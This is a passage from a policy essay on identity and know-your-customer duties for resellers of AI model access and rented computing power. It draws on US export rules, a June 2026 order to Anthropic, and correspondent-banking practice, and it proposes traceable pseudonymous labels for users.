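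Identity checks are more promising for AI training. Renting thousands of advanced chips for weeks costs millions of dollars, which is hard to do with a stolen card or someone else's face. The coalition asked for standards based on factors such as computing power. A rule limited to very large rentals would have exempted most of the coalition's members and kept the part of the rule most relevant to AI.

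Under the BIS proposal, Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity checks if the provider ran an approved programme for detecting and stopping abuse. It would look favourably on providers that shared data with other companies and cooperated with the police. An exemption would have let a provider concentrate on customers' behaviour instead of their identity documents. The coalition complained that BIS had set no timetable for decisions and could revoke an exemption at will, and said few companies would therefore invest in a programme to get one.

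### What became of the proposal

The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which contained the instructions to regulate foreign resellers and require reports of large training runs. The reseller clause therefore lost its clearest legal basis. Trump left in place his own 2021 order, which still supports basic identity checks. Commerce could try to base the reseller clause on that order too, since it covers anyone acting as a "lessee or sub-lessee".

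AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as not enacted. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security approached the problem through export controls on chips instead.

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers covered | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Exporters and holders of controlled chips, including foreign data centres |
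| Customers of concern | All foreign customers | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |
| Minimum size | None for identity checks | More than 12 million units of processing performance |
| Consequence | The seller identifies the customer and may serve it | The chips need a licence |

The newer rule would cover the Jakarta deal, which the older one missed. It also deals better with resale, because it applies to computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese-owned company. A data centre that knows its tenant is renting on behalf of such a company cannot rely on the tenant's own nationality. Sellers must investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries, with no 25% cut-off. According to Morrison Foerster, the control also covers foreign-made equipment containing American chips, however small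 the chips' share of its value.

However, the November rule does nothing about a hacker who rents one ordinary server, even though hackers were the reason for the original proposal. It also does not cover access to models.

### Blacklisting the intermediary

A government can also penalise particular resellers. BIS warned in November that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List, or temporarily bar them from receiving American exports, if they help customers evade its new rule.

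A listing could cut off a data centre's supply of new chips, but it would affect a transfer station much less. The Entity List restricts exports, and BIS has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export. Listing a relay operator would therefore not clearly bar Anthropic from serving it, and Anthropic already tries not to serve such operators. Financial sanctions are broader, because they forbid Americans to deal with the listed party at all, including by hosting its servers. But an operator that takes payment in yuan may have little money within reach of US authorities, and it can reopen under another name.

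The resellers are at least easy to find. Feldman and two co-authors wrote in November 2026 that the resellers advertise openly, and called their sales to China illegal. The legal position probably varies by seller. One that uses stolen cards or false identities is committing fraud, but one that shares a subscription it paid for may only be breaking its contract with the developer, so prosecutors would have a much stronger case against the first.

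H.R. 8283 is a bill in Congress that responds to the theft of American AI models. Any such law must settle whether intermediaries are responsible for carrying the requests used in the theft. If only the company that trains on the answers can be punished, intermediaries have no new reason to turn such customers away. If every intermediary is responsible, an honest aggregator could face penalties for traffic that looked like ordinary programming. A duty to act on a developer's warning would avoid both problems, but it would depend on the developer noticing the theft first.

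### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Commerce's order over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 put the whole burden on the developer, Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter arrived on 12 June. Anthropic says the order required it to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own employees.

The government did not publish the legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

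How well export law fits depends on what Commerce thought Anthropic was exporting:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest fit, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use the API. A control on them would mainly have affected foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous answers.** Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes a model's instructions for a cyberattack.
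- **Any use of the model.** This is the least certain, because it would treat remote use as an export, which the House passed the Remote Access Security Act partly to allow.

Justifying a ban on all foreign users therefore required arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous answers from them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which also sells Anthropic's models. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

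If the report is right, Amazon, an intermediary, found the weakness and told the government, and the shutdown that followed stopped Amazon from selling the models.

An identification programme like the one proposed in 2024 would have helped only a little. It would have sorted accounts into American and foreign, but it counted anyone located in the United States as American, whereas the order also covered foreigners living there. For a company account, it would have identified the company but not the nationality of each employee who used it. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship or residence from every individual, including those who reached Claude through other companies' applications, a check that few governments require any online service to make.

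Rozenshtein argues that Congress should decide when the government may restrict a model, with clear standards and a defined process. The June order had neither. Intermediaries also have an interest in this, because a letter addressed to someone else may force them to withdraw a product from all their customers within hours.

### Duties on distributors in other countries

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 explicitly regulates distributors, but for a different purpose. A company that distributes a high-risk AI system, such as one used to select job applicants, must check that the system carries the required safety marking and comes with the right documents. It must not sell a system it has reason to think breaks the rules. A distributor that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially changes it, takes on the maker's duties.

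These duties protect users from bad products but do not require distributors to find out who their users are. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies further down the chain that build on those models. The 2024 US proposal would instead have required information to pass up the chain, from reseller to provider to government.

China also regulates sellers of AI services, though most transfer stations ignore its rules.

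## Correspondent banking as a model for checking a customer's customers

Banks have long had to serve people they know only through another company. Suppose a shop in Fiji wants to pay a supplier in Texas in dollars. The shop's bank has no American branch, so it keeps an account at a large American bank, which makes the payment. This is called correspondent banking. The American bank, called the correspondent, has the Fijian bank as its customer and no direct dealings with the shop. Large international banks do this for thousands of other banks, according to the 2016 *Guidance on correspondent banking services* from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

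The Fijian bank may also let a smaller bank on another island send payments through its American account, an arrangement bankers call a nested account. The American bank then moves money for customers of a bank it may not know exists. Nested accounts are generally legitimate, because they connect small banks to the international system, but a third bank can also use them to avoid scrutiny. An application that buys model access from an aggregator, which buys it from a cloud platform, is in much the same position as the smaller bank.

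### What a correspondent bank has to know

In the United States, the main rules come from section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual for American bank examiners, explains that a bank must assess the risk of every foreign bank it serves, considering the foreign bank's business, its expected use of the account, its record on money laundering and the quality of supervision in its home country. The American bank must then check periodically that the account's activity fits what the foreign bank told it, though it does not ordinarily have to examine every transaction.

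Stricter rules apply to foreign banks with offshore licences, or with licences from countries that have been singled out over money laundering. The American bank must take reasonable steps to find out whether such a bank has nested banks and, where appropriate, identify them. If the foreign bank's shares are not publicly traded, the American bank must also identify anyone who owns 10% or more. Its procedures must cover when to refuse an account, suspend transactions, report a suspicion or close the account.

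None of this requires the American bank to identify every customer of the foreign bank. FATF states that there is "no expectation, intention or requirement" to do so, which is also the position in the American manual. But a correspondent often learns a lot about those customers anyway.

Each payment includes the payer's and payee's names. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026) call for the correspondent to check for missing details and for useless entries such as "one of my customers". The correspondent can therefore compare the names, which it has not verified, with sanctions lists.

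In their *Joint Fact Sheet on Foreign Correspondent Banking* (2016), the US Treasury and the federal banking regulators say that a bank may need to ask for more information about the activity behind a transaction to meet its duties on suspicious payments and sanctions.

The duty is stronger when the foreign bank's customers can operate the account directly, for example by writing cheques on it. For these "payable-through" accounts, FATF says the correspondent should be able to identify the ultimate user and obtain that person's details on request.

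### How Danske Bank got round the checks

A correspondent learns about its client's customers mainly from the client, which may lie. Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, did so for years. Its Estonian branch attracted customers from outside Estonia, including from Russia, by letting them move large sums with little oversight. It processed $160 billion for them through American banks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*.

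The American banks had asked about the branch's controls, monitoring and customers, and would not have kept the accounts open without answers. By February 2014 at the latest, Danske knew from internal audits, regulators and a whistleblower that some of these customers were making highly suspicious transactions, but it still gave the American banks false information. In December 2022 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, with credit for about $850 million in payments to other authorities.

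The questions did not stop the money, but Danske's answers gave prosecutors a clear lie to charge. The plea covered 2008 to 2016 and came six years after that period ended. Danske also had assets and a reputation to lose, unlike a reseller that can close its website and reopen under another name.

### Banks that left whole regions

The rules also harmed honest customers. Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, found that active correspondents fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew. The fall ranged from 12% in North America to 30% in Latin America. By 2022 about a quarter of the relationships had gone, according to Trade Treasury Payments (2026). Small countries could lose far more, and Trade Finance Global reports a fall of 77.5% in the Cook Islands between 2011 and 2022.

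Money-laundering rules were only part of the cause. In a survey that Rice and von Peter cite, about 40% of banks gave a change in business strategy as a reason for ending relationships. About a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, because of the cost of checks or for other economic reasons, and about 22% cited compliance and reputation. But countries that FATF had repeatedly listed as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents than other countries did.

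Fear of fines probably mattered too. In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas was fined $8.9 billion for breaking American sanctions, having set aside only $1.1 billion. American regulators say that banks correct about 95% of compliance failures without penalty, but bank directors are likely to remember a fine as large as BNP's.

*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) compares exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. Those near a bank branch that had lost a correspondent became less likely to keep exporting, and sold less abroad, than exporters in places where no branch had lost one. Higher sales at home made up only part of the loss, and the firms eventually cut jobs. A later version of the study with the same title, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, reports that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some firms closed.

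Few countries lost access to correspondent banking completely, because payments could usually take a longer route through other banks. So some banks that ended relationships to avoid risk made the payment chain longer and the customer harder to see. A developer that faced heavy penalties for what its resellers' customers did might similarly drop all resellers, or all customers in some countries, and push honest users to transfer stations.

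### Nine duties for a reseller

The banking rules suggest nine duties for a company that resells model access or computing power. The 2024 proposal for cloud providers included several of them.

| Duty | What the reseller would do | Closest banking practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and verify | Check who a customer is, in proportion to the risk | Banks verify their own customers |
| Find beneficial owners | Learn who ultimately owns or controls a company | Identifying owners of 10% or more of some foreign banks |
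| Screen | Compare customers and owners with sanctions lists and the developer's exclusions | Screening names on payments |
| Keep records | Keep the link between each customer and its use for a fixed period | The payer's bank keeps the payer's details |
| Pass on a pseudonym | Attach a number that stays the same for each user but does not reveal the name | The payer's name travels with the payment |
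| Answer trace requests | Explain suspicious use by a deadline | Requests for information about a payment |
| Accept audits | Let an outsider test the checks | Independent audits and site visits |
| Bind the next seller | Put the same duties in every resale contract | Disclosure of nested banks |
| Lose access on failure | Accept restrictions, then closure | Limiting services before ending the relationship |

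The pseudonym is the biggest difference from banking. A correspondent bank sees names and can screen them itself, but a developer that received only numbers would have to trust the reseller's screening. This would spare the developer from keeping a record of everything each named person had asked a model, which could reveal far more than a list of payments.

Rented computing power is closer to a payable-through account, because the tenant logs in and operates the machines directly. The supplier has no prompts to examine, so it has a stronger case for learning the tenant's identity on request. The reseller would attach the number to the rental contract, along with the chip count and the dates.

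The duty to bind the next seller would apply at every step, a point the 2024 proposal left unclear. Sellers would also need a way to detect undeclared resale. American examiners treat payments involving countries where a foreign bank has no known business as a sign of a hidden nested bank. Similarly, if an application for lawyers suddenly sends thousands of programming requests, its developer may have started reselling access. FATF suggests that money-transfer firms could use one account for their own business and another for their customers' payments. If a software company likewise used separate API keys for its own work and its customers' requests, its supplier could spot such a change more easily.

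A foreign bank normally has a licence and a supervisor, and a correspondent bank can look up its disciplinary record. No comparable supervisor examines API aggregators, so AI developers would have to rely on contracts and private audits unless a government created one.

FATF also forbids dealing with shell banks, which have no physical presence in the country that licensed them and no regulated parent group. A similar rule for model access would exclude most of the services the CISPA researchers identified. But those services presumably did not ask developers for permission, so the rule would work mainly by stopping authorised sellers from supplying them.

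### Tracing one request

Suppose that someone uses a writing application whose maker buys model access from an aggregator. The aggregator buys it from a cloud platform, which runs the developer's model on its own servers. With invented numbers, a request would travel like this:

1. The user signs up. The application's maker verifies the person's identity and assigns a random number, 5518.
2. The user types a request, and the application sends it to the aggregator with the maker's API key and the number 5518.
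3. The aggregator recognises the key as belonging to its customer 27 and forwards the request to the cloud with the label 27-5518.
4. The cloud runs the model, returns the answer, and stores the prompt and answer under that label for 30 days.
5. The cloud sends the developer usage figures and warnings for each label, without the prompts.

| Company | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Application's maker | The user's name, proof of identity and number | The user's activity in other applications |
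| Aggregator | The maker's identity and owners, and a log of requests | The user's name |
| Cloud platform | Prompts, answers, labels and the aggregator's identity | The user's name and the maker's identity |
| Developer | Labels, usage figures and warnings | Prompts and names |

Suppose user 5518 spends ten days sending hundreds of versions of one dangerous request, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Because the requests all carry the same label, the cloud's software can connect them. The cloud can then block 27-5518 immediately without disturbing the aggregator's other customers.

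The cloud provider then asks the aggregator for an explanation, and the aggregator passes the question to the application's maker. FATF's sample questions for banks need little change: how long has this person been a customer, what is the account for, and does the activity fit? The maker can answer them without naming the user. If the user is a security researcher with permission to run such tests, the cloud provider can lift the block. Otherwise the maker closes the account, preserves its records, and identifies the user to the police if they have legal authority to ask.

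FATF expects banks to answer "in a timely fashion" but doesn't specify a number of days. A trace would need a deadline because the cloud deletes prompts after 30 days. If the aggregator and the application's maker took 15 days each, the explanation would arrive just as the cloud deleted the prompts, unless it had set aside the flagged ones.

The label identifies an account, so someone who used two applications would have two labels. To connect activity across sellers, CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, which are short codes computed from a text. Two companies that received the same suspicious prompt would get the same code and could discover the match without showing each other the prompt. Internet companies already share hashes of terrorist material. However, changing one word changes an ordinary hash, so the database would catch copied prompts much more reliably than reworded ones.

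### Dishonest sellers and borrowed faces

A dishonest reseller could complete all the paperwork with invented customer numbers. It could assign a hundred of them to one heavy user, so that a distillation campaign looked like the work of a hundred light users.

The best check would be a test purchase, in which an auditor opens an account under a name the reseller does not recognise, sends harmless requests, and asks the cloud provider whether they all arrived with the same label. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision similarly recommends that correspondents test samples of payment messages. The cloud provider or developer should choose the auditor, since a Super Micro manager allegedly arranged a "friendly" one. The committee also says that the officer in charge of money-laundering checks should have no responsibility for a line of business, though a reseller with three employees would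 struggle to separate the two jobs.

Test purchases would expose a reseller that mislabelled all its customers, but could miss one that cheated only for a favoured group, as Danske's Estonian branch did. The remaining deterrents against such a reseller are prosecution and loss of supply, which matter most to a business that also has honest customers to lose.

Bought identities are harder to deal with because an honest reseller may accept them. A trace could end with someone in a poor country who sold a scan of their face and has never used the model. Requiring more face checks would increase demand for these scans. Qian warns that buyers can reuse them to fabricate employment records or make deepfakes, leaving the person who sold them with the legal and reputational consequences.

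Even if the name behind the label were false, the cloud provider could still link the requests from 5518 and block them without knowing who had sent them. Police would have to treat the verified name as a lead and check payments and devices before accusing anyone.

Face checks also cost criminals less when they can reuse the same face. A $30 scan adds $30 to the cost of an account if it works at one seller, but only $3 per account if it works at ten. Sellers could prevent reuse by pooling their face data, but the pool would be a valuable target for thieves. If sellers asked for faces only where the danger justified it, fewer people's faces would be worth buying.

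### Privacy and small firms

In this design, identity documents stay with the company closest to the user, which may be a tiny firm with poor security. It could hire a specialist to check and store them, as Anthropic does. The user's label is sensitive too because it links their questions, and a year of questions about illness, money and work could identify someone without any list of names. Each application could limit this risk by giving a user a different label for each developer and replacing the labels regularly. Because the cloud keeps prompts for only 30 days, a label that lasted for years would add little to detection.

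The numbers should also be random. Hashing a passport number would be a poor substitute, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a computer could quickly try them all.

Each bank in a payment chain now repeats much the same checks (Smets 2025, *Cross-border payments*). In the Bank for International Settlements' Project Mandala, the sender's bank instead checks the payment once against all the relevant rules and issues a proof that the other banks can verify, while protecting the parties' privacy. The project has tested this for sanctions and for limits on moving capital. For model access, a similar proof could show a developer that a user had passed an identity check, was on no sanctions list and lived in a supported country, without revealing the user's name.

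A shared proof would also help small firms, which repeated checks could ruin. An application with 2,000 users who each pay $10 a month would spend $78,000 to verify them all at the Commerce Department's 2024 estimate of $39 a check, or almost four months' revenue. At the hosting industry's lowest estimate of $500 a check, it would spend $1 million, more than four years' revenue. The Basel Committee accepts basic checks for an individual with a small balance and routine transactions, and most users of a writing application would qualify for something similar.

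Small firms might lose more from being cut off than from the cost of the checks. FATF describes a "cascade" in which banks close their riskiest customers' accounts to keep their own correspondent banks. An aggregator worried about losing its supply might likewise drop every security company, or every application from a particular country. FATF wants correspondents to explain their concerns, consider restricting services before ending them, and consider giving notice so the client can find an alternative.

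FATF lists confusion over whether banks had to know their customers' customers as one reason banks withdrew from correspondent relationships. Rules for AI could avoid similar confusion by stating that a developer is not liable for every user of a reseller it has properly checked.

### Open models and thresholds

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a seller. If checks became too tiresome, some users would switch to these models, and no developer or cloud provider would see their requests. Rice and von Peter worry about a similar effect in banking, where people who lose access to correspondent banks may turn to less regulated channels.

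The checks would therefore be worth having only for abilities that open models lack, and regulators would have to drop them as open models caught up. Identity checks on customers who rent computing power could still cover some people who run the largest open models, but not those who use their own machines.

Limiting the strict checks to risky uses would reduce the cost, the loss of privacy and the incentive to switch. The difficulty is deciding what counts as risky. The number of requests would be a poor test, because a limit low enough to catch the accounts used for distillation would also catch ordinary programmers. A test based on the model's abilities would be harder to avoid, since every account would need the check before its first request. A simple version might look like this:

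| Use | Check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use of a widely available model | Payment details and a stable number |
| Restricted abilities, such as advanced hacking | Verified identity and, for companies, owners |
| Resale of model access or computing power | All nine duties |
| Renting a large amount of computing power | Verified tenant and owners, number of chips and dates |

Size is a better test for computing power, because training a large model takes many chips. The November 2026 export rule uses such a test, but a tenant renting 300 Blackwell chips from each of four unconnected hosts would have about twice the limit without exceeding it at any one host. Regulators could add up the four rentals if every host reported the same identification number for the tenant. That number would have to belong to the tenant's ultimate owner, because otherwise the tenant could sign each contract through a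 different subsidiary.
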